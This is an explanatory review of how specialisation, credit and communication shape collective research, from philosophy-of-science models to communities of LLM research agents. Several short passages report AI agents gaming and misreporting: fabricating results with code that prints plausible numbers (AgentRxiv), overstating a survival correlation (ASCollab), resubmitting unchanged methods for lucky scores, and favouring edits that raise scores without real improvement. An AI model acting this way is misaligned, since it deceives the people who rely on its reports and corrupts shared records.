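Specialists help a group only if other agents follow them on the specialists' own subject. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 48 agents that exchanged beliefs and judged 20 statements about which drugs treat which diseases. In some groups, all 48 agents ran on the same general Llama model. In the mixed groups, six agents ran on that model and the other 42 ran on 14 versions of Llama trained for particular fields, three agents per version.

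Each agent first judged a statement alone. Then, in each of ten rounds, it saw how many of its network neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their roles, and judged the statement again. In some groups, each agent's role matched its model, so an agent with the clinical model had the role "clinical physician". In other groups, the researchers assigned the roles at random.

| Groups | Agents sharing the most common view, at first | After ten rounds |
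|---|---|---|
| General model only, random labels | 93% | 97% |
| Mixed models, random labels | 70% | 88% |
| Mixed models, matching labels | 72% | 86% |

Matching the labels to the models had no detectable effect on how much agreement grew. It might have had one if agents had deferred more to a physician that really ran on a clinical model. Labels did affect individual agents. When every agent ran on the general model, giving them different labels made them change their beliefs about twice as much per round as giving them all the same label, but they often changed back.

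The mixed groups showed little sign of fixed leaders. Lasting differences between agents explained only 5.75% of the variation in influence with random labels and 2.95% with matching ones.

This doesn't settle whether expertise survives, because the study measured agreement and not whether the final beliefs were right. A group can move from 70% to 88% agreement by adopting its experts' view or by overruling them. The supposed experts were only three of the 48 agents in a mixed group, and they ran on the clinical model, which judged 70% of the statements correctly before any discussion, the same as the general model. A model trained for conversation in several languages got 85% right, and one trained for cybersecurity got 80%. Savcisens and colleagues had chosen statements on which the clinical model tended to disagree with the others, so these figures are a poor guide to its general medical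 knowledge.

A stronger test would use experts that are clearly more accurate on one subject and check whether the group's answers on that subject move towards theirs. Tak and colleagues came closer to this with a card puzzle for groups of three agents. When only one agent began with the right answer, its knowledge often spread only partially.

### Conditions for a useful division

Scores can sort agents usefully only if the agents' skills differ or grow with use. Copies of one model with the same tools and no memory do every job equally well, so only luck separates their scores. If clients then hire the top scorer for each skill, they create specialists that are no better at it than the other agents. When agents have different models, tools or accumulated notes, their scores can reflect real differences in skill.

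Feedback must also distinguish between tasks. Suppose every project needs a proof by agent A and code by agent B, and succeeds only if both work. With the success rates from the first example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of projects succeed. If the system scores both agents on the whole project, each gets about 0.72, and nobody can tell from the scores that A would be a poor choice for the code. Checking the proof and the code separately solves this problem. A shared reward was enough to train Avalon-M1 because the training compared thousands of teams, which revealed the kinds of role that tend to go with success. A reputation system usually has to judge each agent from far fewer jobs.

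The work also has to be plentiful and varied. If 90% of jobs in the first example were proofs, sending everything to A would succeed 87% of the time, and dividing the work would succeed 89% of the time. The gain from a score for each skill would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2, and B would rarely get a chance to show that it can code.

Extra agents also seem to find more to do when a task allows several approaches. In Avalon-M1's open-ended training tasks, having twice as many hired agents was associated with about 58% more code, compared with about 24% more in tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification, though more code isn't necessarily better code. Coordination took 12% of working time in teams with one hired agent and 30% in teams with eight, so dividing the work helps only if the gains outweigh the extra time spent coordinating.

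### Telling a useful division from an arbitrary one

The first thing to check is whether the agents have divided the work. Mutual information between agent and job type is a better measure of this than how much each agent concentrates on one task, since ten agents that all write only proofs are concentrated but have divided nothing. Mutual information is how much knowing which agent did a job reveals about the kind of job it was. With two agents and equal numbers of proofs and coding jobs, it is 1 bit if each agent does only one kind and 0 if both do the same mix. If one agent does 80% proofs and 20% coding and the other does the reverse, it is 0.28 bits.

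Swapping the agents' jobs tests whether the division is useful. In the first example, success falls from 85% to 55% if A and B exchange jobs. If they had identical skills, the swap would change nothing. Random assignment, another baseline, succeeds 70% of the time, which is 15 points below the good division and 15 points above the reversed one.

Rerunning the process can mislead when skills grow with use. Different agents may become the database expert in different runs. Even though the choice of expert is arbitrary, each run may still produce a real one. Swapping the agents' jobs late in a run detects this, because results drop at first and then recover as the agents learn their new jobs.

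A useful division of labour may have nothing to do with reputation, since agents can also specialise because of their instructions, tools or training. To test whether the scores matter, a researcher can shuffle them among the agents before clients choose whom to hire. If the group does just as well with shuffled scores, the scores are not helping clients match agents to jobs.

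## How can credit keep researchers working on different approaches?

Agents with different skills have an obvious reason to divide their work. Researchers with identical skills may also need to spread out across approaches, because nobody knows in advance which one will succeed. If they all choose the most promising approach and it fails, the community has no alternative under way. Philosophers of science have built simple models of how credit and communication can keep some researchers working on approaches that most researchers consider worse.

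### Why a community needs people on the worse method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether a community of perfectly rational scientists could still be badly organised. One of his examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was large enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if the evidence at the time favoured their opponents.

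It can make sense for a scientist in a community to believe one theory and work on its rival, because the community needs only one of its members to succeed. The same choice makes little sense for someone who works alone and wants the truth.

Suppose six researchers want to solve a problem and can use either of two methods. If n of them work on a method, its chance of success is:

- **Method A:** 0.7 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)
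- **Method B:** 0.4 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

One researcher has a 28% chance with A and a 16% chance with B, so each of the six would judge A better. But a sixth researcher on A raises its chance only from 64.6% to 66.7%, while the first researcher on B raises its chance from zero to 16%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − chance of A) × (1 − chance of B)

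| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.646 | 0.160 | 0.702 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.609 | 0.256 | 0.709 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.549 | 0.314 | 0.690 |

The community does best with four researchers on A and two on B. Of these four options, it does worst if everyone makes the choice that looks best individually.

The example uses one of Kitcher's formulas for a method's chance of success, p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N researchers, dividing them is then best if:

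ln(p₁ / p₂) < kN

A community should divide its effort if it is large, if a few people are enough to make progress, or if the methods are about equally promising.

### How self-interest can divide the work

Kitcher then imagined scientists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of the prize, so a researcher's expected credit is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With n researchers on A and m on B, someone on A gains by switching if:

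chance of B with m + 1 people / (m + 1) > chance of A with n people / n

In the example, suppose a successful method earns one unit of credit and all six researchers start on A:

1. Each expects 0.667/6 = 0.111. A researcher who moves to B alone expects 0.160, so one of them moves.
2. The five who remain on A now expect 0.129 each. A second researcher on B would expect 0.256/2 = 0.128, so none of them follows.
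3. The researcher on B expects 0.160 and would get only 0.111 by returning to A, so that researcher stays too.

The group settles with five researchers on A and one on B, which gives it a 70.2% chance of success. This is better than the 66.7% it would have if everyone used A, the better method, but slightly below the 70.9% it would have with the best split, four on A and two on B. The best split would not last, because either researcher on B could raise their expected credit from 0.128 to 0.129 by moving to A.

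Self-interest can fail to keep researchers on different methods if a method needs several people before it has much chance of success. Suppose 20 researchers choose between two methods, A and B, that cannot both succeed. With six or more people, A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 30% chance. With fewer than six, a method's full chance is multiplied by 3x² − 2x³, where x is the number of people divided by six. This is Kitcher's other formula, in which progress starts slowly and speeds up once a team has formed.

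If all 20 researchers work on A, each has an expected credit of 0.030. A researcher who moved to B alone would have a 2.2% chance of success, for an expected credit of 0.022, so nobody moves. Two who moved together would have a 7.8% chance, or 0.039 each, so both would gain. Others would then gain by joining them until six people worked on B, and the community's chance of success would rise from 60% to 90%. Kitcher therefore suggests that laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once may help a community explore.

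### What if only the first discoverer gets credit?

Under science's priority rule, credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was very close. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little, so society has little reason to reward it. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that in such cases the rule helps to allocate researchers efficiently among projects.

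The rule makes the less promising method less attractive, because its users may succeed and still receive no credit. This can happen in the six-person example, though not in Kitcher's version, where only one method can succeed. Suppose that when both methods succeed, each is equally likely to succeed first. With five researchers on A, the rule lowers the expected credit of the lone researcher on B from 0.160 to 0.108. That researcher would expect 0.111 on A, and so switches, leaving all six on A.

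The outcome changes if credit reflects what each person adds. Suppose each researcher's share is the amount by which their method's chance would fall without them, again awarded only if the method comes first. With four researchers on A and two on B, those on A expect 0.053 each and would get 0.042 on B. Those on B expect 0.067 each and would get 0.033 on A. Nobody gains by switching, so the community keeps the best split. Whether the priority rule preserves variety therefore depends on how people on the same project share the credit, and measuring each person's contribution is harder than checking who finished first.

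Even finding out who finished first can be difficult. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the way news of discoveries spreads through a community can put some scientists at a disadvantage under the priority rule.

### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists know which methods exist and how promising they are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who must search for good approaches. A grid of 101 by 101 squares represents a research topic. Each square is one approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist can learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it contains two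 hills.

Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving around the grid:

- **Controls** try to move uphill and ignore what everyone else has done.
- **Followers** move to a neighbouring square that someone has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited one.
- **Mavericks** prefer unvisited neighbouring squares and turn back when they start going downhill.

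Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took about 6,000 rounds, and ten followers never did. Four hundred followers visited only 17% of the valuable squares, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck. They recommended a mixture of the two, reasoning that being a maverick probably costs more, although their simulations didn't include costs. However, ten mavericks alone visited 12% of the valuable squares, enough to explain the whole increase.

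#### Errors in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in two of the original program's rules. Controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. Isolated followers stepped back and forth between two squares because the program let them return to a square that was no better than the one they were on.

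| Rule | Ten scientists found both peaks, original program | Ten scientists found both peaks, corrected rules | Average rounds for 200 scientists, corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 33 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 43 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 49 |

Mavericks also did worse in the new simulations, although the errors affected only the other two rules. Once the rules were corrected, the scientists who ignored everyone else were the fastest of the three groups.

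Alexander and colleagues then counted the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. Without any mavericks, 100 followers visited 23% of the valuable squares. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers visited 21%. The mixed group did better only because of the mavericks' own discoveries.

Scientists who all use the same rule can still spread out. In one simulation, every scientist turned away from anyone who came too close. A group of 100 typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 54 for mavericks and 41 for controls. These scientists also had a small chance of sensing the direction of the nearest peak, which may partly explain their speed.

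Scientists benefit from learning from others only if a change that helps one is likely to help another. Alexander and colleagues tested this with scientists who each held a set of up to 96 beliefs, where the value of one belief could depend on others. When those values were random, copying a change that had helped someone else made almost no difference. When similar sets of beliefs had similar values, copying greatly reduced the time scientists needed. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, adds that learning from others and using a variety of search methods pay off only on sufficiently difficult problems.

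#### A division that does help

Thoma (2015) argues in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* that the original rules represented science poorly, because followers often repeated work whose results were already available and nobody could see or move beyond the neighbouring squares. In her model, "explorers" look for approaches far from anyone else's, while "extractors" choose an unexplored approach close to the best one someone else has found. A young economist who read Keynes's *General Theory* and worked out its consequences would be an extractor.

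When scientists could see and move only one square, groups of only explorers made the fastest early progress. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, compared with 8% for an even mix of explorers and extractors. Extractors benefited only when a successful explorer passed right beside them, which rarely happened. When scientists could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best.

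Mixed groups were also more consistent. With a range of ten squares, the standard deviation of results after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for all-extractor groups and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers. But when scientists could see and reach the whole grid, progress slowed again, apparently because extractors neglected the lower hill as soon as someone found the higher one.

In Thoma's simulations, extractors with a range of ten in mixed groups found more than four times as much value per move as explorers. A scientist who wanted only to make important discoveries would therefore choose to be an extractor, although the group needs explorers too. Thoma suggests that grants for novel work and the fame that comes with new ideas may make exploring attractive enough. Her simulations fix the number of each type, so they don't test whether such rewards would produce a good mixture.

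### Can researchers communicate too much?

Even if credit attracts researchers to an unpopular approach, one disappointing result may drive them all away from it. Zollman (2007) found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a community can reach the truth more often when its members see fewer of each other's results. Zollman used a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced in 1998. It is a two-armed bandit, named after slot machines, where a player learns how well an arm pays only by pulling it.

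Suppose doctors can prescribe an old drug or a new one:

1. The old drug works for 50% of patients. The new drug works for either 50.1% or 49.9%, and the doctors don't know which. In fact it is the better drug.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 50%.
3. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients, looks at their own results and those of their contacts, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

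The evidence about the new drug changes a doctor's odds as follows:

new odds that it is better = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(successes − failures)

A doctor who is 52% sure that a new drug is better than the old one might see it work for 485 of 1,000 patients. The 30 more failures than successes lower the odds that the new drug is better by about 11%. The doctor's belief drops to 49%, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. A result at least this bad happens about one time in six, even though the new drug is better.

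Doctors who prescribe the old drug learn nothing about the new one, so if they all abandon the new drug, they get no further evidence that could change their minds. In a fully connected group, everyone sees an unlucky result at once and they may all stop prescribing the new drug. In a ring, where each doctor sees the results of two others, some are likely to continue with the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman simulated groups of three to ten and found that groups with fewer links were right more often but took longer to agree.

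These doctors see each other's evidence, but they fail when they stop producing it too soon. This differs from a cascade, where agents fail because they see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2010) showed that strong initial beliefs can also keep both options open, because stubborn researchers need more evidence before they switch. But if researchers have both strong beliefs and few links to each other, they can disagree indefinitely and never settle on the better option. The variety has to last long enough for the group to test the options, but end in agreement.

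David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), where agents search for good solutions to a complex problem. Each agent copies its best neighbour if that neighbour has a better solution, and otherwise tries a small change to its own solution. Well-connected groups improve faster at first, but they soon all hold the same solution, which small changes may be unable to improve. Sparsely connected groups keep several solutions for longer and eventually find better ones. On simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best solution, the links affect only how quickly the group finds it.

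#### Only for hard problems and small groups

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% or more, they could detect no advantage, because the options are different enough that one unlucky batch of trials rarely misleads anyone.

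Larger groups also produce enough evidence to make up for bad luck. With 100 researchers and success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the fully connected group reached the truth in 99.1% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group, a long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point. Smaller batches of data increased the ring's advantage in accuracy, because small samples are more often misleading.

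Rosenstock and colleagues never found the fully connected group doing better in this model, so their results limit Zollman's finding but don't reverse it. They point out that the finding applies when good evidence is scarce, which is when researchers have little reason to ignore each other's data. They would rather researchers kept testing both options or demanded more data before deciding. A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this advice. When its agents often tried the option they thought worse, fully connected groups did better than rings.

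Agents can also share everything but adopt any better solution they see, rather than always the best one. In the simulations behind *Better than Best*, a fully connected group that did this could outperform a very sparsely connected group whose members always adopted the best solution they saw. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many such methods, including reluctance to change, errors in passing on information and sparse links, work because they keep different solutions in use for longer.

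### Which conditions preserve variety?

Each way of preserving variety in these models depends on particular conditions.

| Feature | How it preserves variety | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit within each method | Crowding reduces each person's share | Researchers know the methods' chances, and one person can make a useful start |
| Teams that move together | They can start a method that needs several people | Someone has the authority to move a team |
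| Extra reward for novelty | It makes exploring worthwhile for individuals | Other researchers can find and develop the explorers' results |
| Few links between researchers | An unlucky result reaches fewer people | The options are nearly equal, evidence is scarce and the group can wait |
| Continued testing of both options | Evidence about the less popular option keeps arriving | Researchers accept worse expected results in the short run |

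Most of the models also assume that researchers can trust reported successes. Kitcher's scientists can always recognise a right answer, and Weisberg and Muldoon's never misjudge the importance of an approach. Alexander and colleagues point out that if reports can be wrong, mavericks may avoid a valuable approach for a long time because someone else mistakenly dismissed it. Someone then has to repeat earlier work, but a rule that rewards only new discoveries gives researchers little reason to. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) makes this objection to Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule. Their defence assumes that the first reported result will hold up when others repeat the work.

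## Do communities of AI researchers accumulate knowledge or narrow it?

AI agents can now take a research project from a question to a written report, so researchers can build the kinds of community that philosophers of science could only simulate. A community can accumulate knowledge and narrow it at the same time. It accumulates knowledge when later work builds on earlier results and the community gets further than its members would alone. It narrows knowledge when its members explore fewer questions and methods, even if each piece of work is sound.

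### Sixteen agents and a cancer archive

Liu and colleagues built their research community, called ASCollab, around public data on three kinds of cancer. Sixteen agents, all running on GPT-4o, worked for 40 rounds. The instructions named no research question and asked only for findings that were new, well supported and important. Each round had four steps:

1. Every agent led one project. It could search the published literature and the community's own archive, analyse the data, and invite collaborators from the public registry of papers and citations, which also listed each agent's expertise.
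2. Two other agents reviewed each report and its code without knowing who had written it. They scored its support, soundness, significance and originality.
3. A separate agent compared groups of four related reports and scored each one.
4. The best half of the reports entered the archive, and the archived papers they cited gained citations.

The researchers also ran agents with ASCollab's settings and budget but without its registry or archive, so each agent could look back only at its own work. They then took the highest-scoring reports from each version. Almost half of the isolated agents' top findings overlapped, so the researchers removed repeats to get 25 different ones, while ASCollab's top 25 contained no duplicates. An expert in computational drug discovery also rated ASCollab's findings as more novel and better supported.

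The archive and the review process probably explain the difference. Agents with access to the archive could see that someone had already reported a finding, while isolated agents could not. Review also discouraged repetition, because reviewers scored originality and could search the archive. Similar reports then competed directly, which made it harder for two versions of one finding to score well.

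Agents 5 and 16 often worked together at first, but collaboration later shifted towards agent 13, so the early partnerships did not form a permanent centre. Reports with collaborators scored higher than solo reports, even though reviewers did not know who had written them. But agents chose when to collaborate, and may have done so on their more promising projects.

The comparison removed the registry, the archive and collaboration at once, so it cannot show whether visible citations and acceptance counts helped, did harm or made no difference. Hiding those numbers while keeping the archive would test that. All the agents ran on one model from 2024, and the expert ratings came from one person who assessed only the kidney cancer findings.

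One report that Liu and colleagues present in detail shows both the promise and the danger of a shared archive. An agent took another agent's finding about ferroptosis, a form of cell death that depends on iron, and extended it to three more genes in kidney cancer. Human scientists later published a study linking one of those genes to the disease. But the agent also reported that all three genes correlate significantly with patients' survival, which its printed results do not support. In its models for those genes, the only significant predictor was a second measure of survival time, which would predict survival regardless of the gene. Reviewers could read the code but not run it, and the report ranked first in its group of four. Later agents can build on such a claim once it is in the archive.

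### What sharing papers adds

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave teams of agents, which they call laboratories, a shared server for their papers. Each laboratory read the literature, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The laboratories looked for ways of prompting GPT-4o mini that raised its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. This score was the study's single measure of progress. The model scored 70.2% without any special method.

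| Laboratories | Papers written | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| One, unable to read its earlier papers | 40 | 73.8% |
| One, reading five earlier papers each time | 40 | 78.2% |
| Three, reading each other's papers | 120 | 79.8% |

The laboratory that could not consult its earlier papers stopped improving after about ten papers. The laboratory that could consult them kept improving and scored 4.4 percentage points higher, a difference of 22 problems. Its best method also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on other tests, for example from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions, so the method was useful beyond the original set of problems.

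The benefit of having three laboratories is less clear. They solved eight more problems than the single laboratory, but they had three times as many attempts, which raises the best score through luck alone. They cost $280 to run, compared with $92. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers each, the three had written about 21 in total, so sharing saved time but hardly any work. Schmidgall and Moor also found that the laboratories sometimes ran overlapping experiments.

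Most of the discoveries were variations on known methods. The best one had the model produce several lines of reasoning and combine them by confidence, much as existing techniques do. Some papers also contained invented results. When an experiment failed to run, agents sometimes replaced it with code that printed plausible numbers. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any score.

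#### Sharing without criticism

A shared record is only one part of a research community. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested several parts separately. Its agents share the best program found so far, every result and a list of failed ideas. They also criticise each other's proposals before spending computing time on them, and they form new teams when progress stops. The researchers removed these features in turn while keeping the experiment budget the same. In the table, higher scores are better for the first three tasks and lower scores are better for the last.

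| Task | Full system | No comments on each other's work | Fixed teams | No sharing at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

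The full system did best on every task. But on both drug tasks, agents that shared results without commenting on them did worse than agents that shared nothing. This may be because sharing the best program leads every agent to start from it, and no agent criticises weak proposals for improving it. The table has only one score for each version and task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

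Another test suggests that a good record is of limited use to an agent working alone. Gao and colleagues took the best language-model program from 50 earlier experiments and gave it, with the list of failed ideas, to a single agent and to a team. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. The team found seven in 93, and the single agent had never proposed the first of them. The researchers matched the number of experiments but not the amount of text the agents wrote, so the team used more computing power for its discussions.

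### AI researchers start out alike

Communities of agents can do better than isolated agents and still explore less than human scientists. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with human papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. The ideas came from five models and five ways of organising the agents, including self-criticism, discussion among agents with different roles and tournaments between ideas. The agents started each idea from five related papers, and in four of the five set-ups they could search for more. All the prompts asked for novelty.

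| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance in meaning between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance in meaning from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

About 90% of the agents' ideas included a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question. Searching the literature moved ideas further from the starting papers without making them much more varied as a group. Mixing models did not add much variety either. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap to human papers.

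Part of the gap comes from how the researchers made the comparison. A human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited just one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, whereas the agents had all five in front of them. The citation score is also rough. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang used the citations of the most similar human papers, which only weakly predict a paper's own citations (a correlation of 0.155). The finding about variety is more robust, since it held in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas of all, although it matched human work on the citation score.

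Some of this sameness comes from the models' habit of connecting separate lines of research, according to Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers, identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ones. The humans more often tried to explain a result, measure something or find out where a method fails. The prompt may have encouraged this difference, because it asked the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given.

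*IDEAFix* (2026) found that ideas from different companies' models resemble each other. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with language models produce less varied ideas than separate people do. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 95% of 4,000 generated research ideas were duplicates.

Instructions can also lead a whole group of agents to similar topics. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own topics and mostly stayed within computer systems and tools for AI. In one run, 7 of 15 candidate topics concerned compression, storage and similar matters, which matched limits in the agent's instructions. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly proposed studies of language models and of research practice. Many agents with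 the same instructions could share such a bias without seeing each other's work.

This sameness arose because the agents' private signals were alike from the start, much as similar models make similar errors in a vote. It is not herding, because the agents in these studies generally worked apart and had nobody to follow.

### Similar agents on one project

In a team, it can be hard to tell whether agents agree because they think alike or because they follow each other. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent several days further training a language model. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public dataset as their main source without testing it against any other. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. Attempts to diversify failed, and by the fourth day all four were refining a single model. They could read each other's files early on, but they did not write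 shared notes or borrow each other's models until almost 16 hours in. Shared habits therefore probably explain the first choice better than imitation does, while later sharing brought the agents' work even closer together.

Copies of the same model can get different results on the same task. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports eight separate runs with final scores ranging from 68.3 to 100. Each run tended to settle on one kind of solution and keep refining it. Sharing work after the stronger runs had pulled ahead could have helped the weaker ones. But if all eight had shared their work from the first hour, they might have all settled on one of the poorer solutions, as happened to well-connected groups in Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

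A narrow search can still produce good results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), groups of five agents tried to reduce faults such as deception in small language models. They shared a forum and a leaderboard that ranked methods by score. Across ten faults, the variety of their ideas stayed about level or fell slightly while their scores kept rising, and groups that explored more widely did not do better. On all seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

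The agents' gains also held up on a test they had never seen. That check matters because a higher leaderboard score doesn't always mean a better system. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents that come to rely on a few kinds of edit because those edits reliably raise the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system. In the experiment on faults, monitoring showed that some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better result by chance.

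Giving agents different specialities can widen a search. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), proposals from a group of specialists formed the equivalent of 74 distinct clusters, compared with 39 for a single generalist. None of the specialists' proposals were near-duplicates, compared with 10% of the generalist's. However, the measure compares wording, so specialists may score well partly because each speciality has its own vocabulary.

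### What concentrates citations?

Shared papers can also narrow a community if everyone reads the same few. Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, simulated this with CiteAgent. Its agents play authors who find collaborators, discuss a draft, search for literature and choose what to cite. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3 70B and added papers to real citation networks until the largest held 5,000.

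The simulated networks shared several features with human citation networks. Citations mostly followed a power law, in which the share of papers with k citations falls roughly as k^−α. If α were 3, papers with 100 citations would be a thousand times rarer than papers with 10. As the networks grew, the number of citations rose faster than the number of papers, and the typical chain of citations linking two papers became shorter. Papers from countries with many authors also cited work from their own country more.

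To find out what concentrated the citations, Ji and colleagues compared three versions:

- **Normal search:** the search engine finds papers on the topic and shows the author the 20 most cited of them.
- **Random search:** the engine finds 100 relevant papers and shows 20 of them at random.
- **Hidden citations:** the engine works normally, but the author cannot see any citation figures.

Random search reduced concentration with all three models and had a larger effect than hiding citation counts, which made a difference with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 but little with GPT-3.5. Citation counts keep much of their influence when authors cannot see them, because the search engine still uses them to select which papers authors see. Visible counts can also narrow agents' choices without affecting search results, as they did in Chupilkin's experiment on choosing papers to read, where the papers appeared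 in random order.

The normal search engine favours highly cited papers by design, so it accounts for some of the concentration of citations in the simulation. The simulation's resemblance to human science is therefore weak evidence that the agents cite papers for the same reasons humans do. Ji and colleagues also found that high self-citation in large countries, which could be mistaken for national favouritism, disappeared when they gave every country the same chance of having authors.

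Collaboration seemed to keep the simulated authors from repeating themselves. When each paper had only one author, the agents wrote more repetitive papers and published fewer. The study did not measure whether the most cited papers were the best.

### Grants, judges and sceptics

ASCollab and AgentRxiv had few members. Asaria and colleagues built and run a much larger society of ten thousand agents. A few hundred of these agents, called principal investigators, propose projects and direct the others.

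Computing time is the scarce resource. A human "mayor" issues a call with a topic, a budget and a time limit. Each lead agent then decides whether to propose a project or to decline and explain why. Three judges independently score every proposal, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth the computing time, and one on whether it is bold enough. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants.

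The lead agents also have different roles. Some are risk-taking mavericks and others are more cautious followers, both modelled on those in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations. A third group, the sceptics, apply for grants to repeat or refute other agents' findings, and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Laboratories present their results to each other only at periodic conferences. The delay is meant to keep different approaches in use for longer, as sparse communication did in Zollman's model.

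#### One line of work and a disputed result

The mayor's first direction was to improve the initial training of language models, but it did not specify a method. The laboratories read the literature and converged on "growing" a model, which means building it from a smaller trained model instead of training it from scratch.

The work that followed is a good example of accumulation. One of the first laboratories found a small gain but could not say whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another found that the conclusion could depend on how the computing was counted. A third, which had no part in the earlier work, proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count all the computing the grown model had used. It reported that growing a model reached the same quality with about 30% less computing than training from scratch. Repeated runs from scratch differed from one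 another by about a hundredth of the gap between the two methods, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the result.

Other laboratories tested the same claim without communicating, and they did not all reach the same answer. Asaria and colleagues describe the society as split, and the mayor has issued a new call to settle the question. Differences in the training text or the set-up could explain the disagreement, since the third laboratory's baseline differed noticeably from the earlier paper's. Nobody would have discovered the disagreement if the other laboratories had simply copied the first good result.

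The convergence is harder to interpret. The agents may all have favoured the same idea, as the studies of AI-generated ideas would suggest. The mayor also wrote each later call in response to the laboratories' papers, so funding followed the topic they had already chosen. When one call named no direction, laboratories proposed work unrelated to growing models. Calls therefore seem to strongly influence how narrow the society becomes.

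The judges may matter too. The judge that looked for boldness scored the same proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two did. Asaria and colleagues do not yet know whether the agents proposed few bold ideas or the judge was too harsh.

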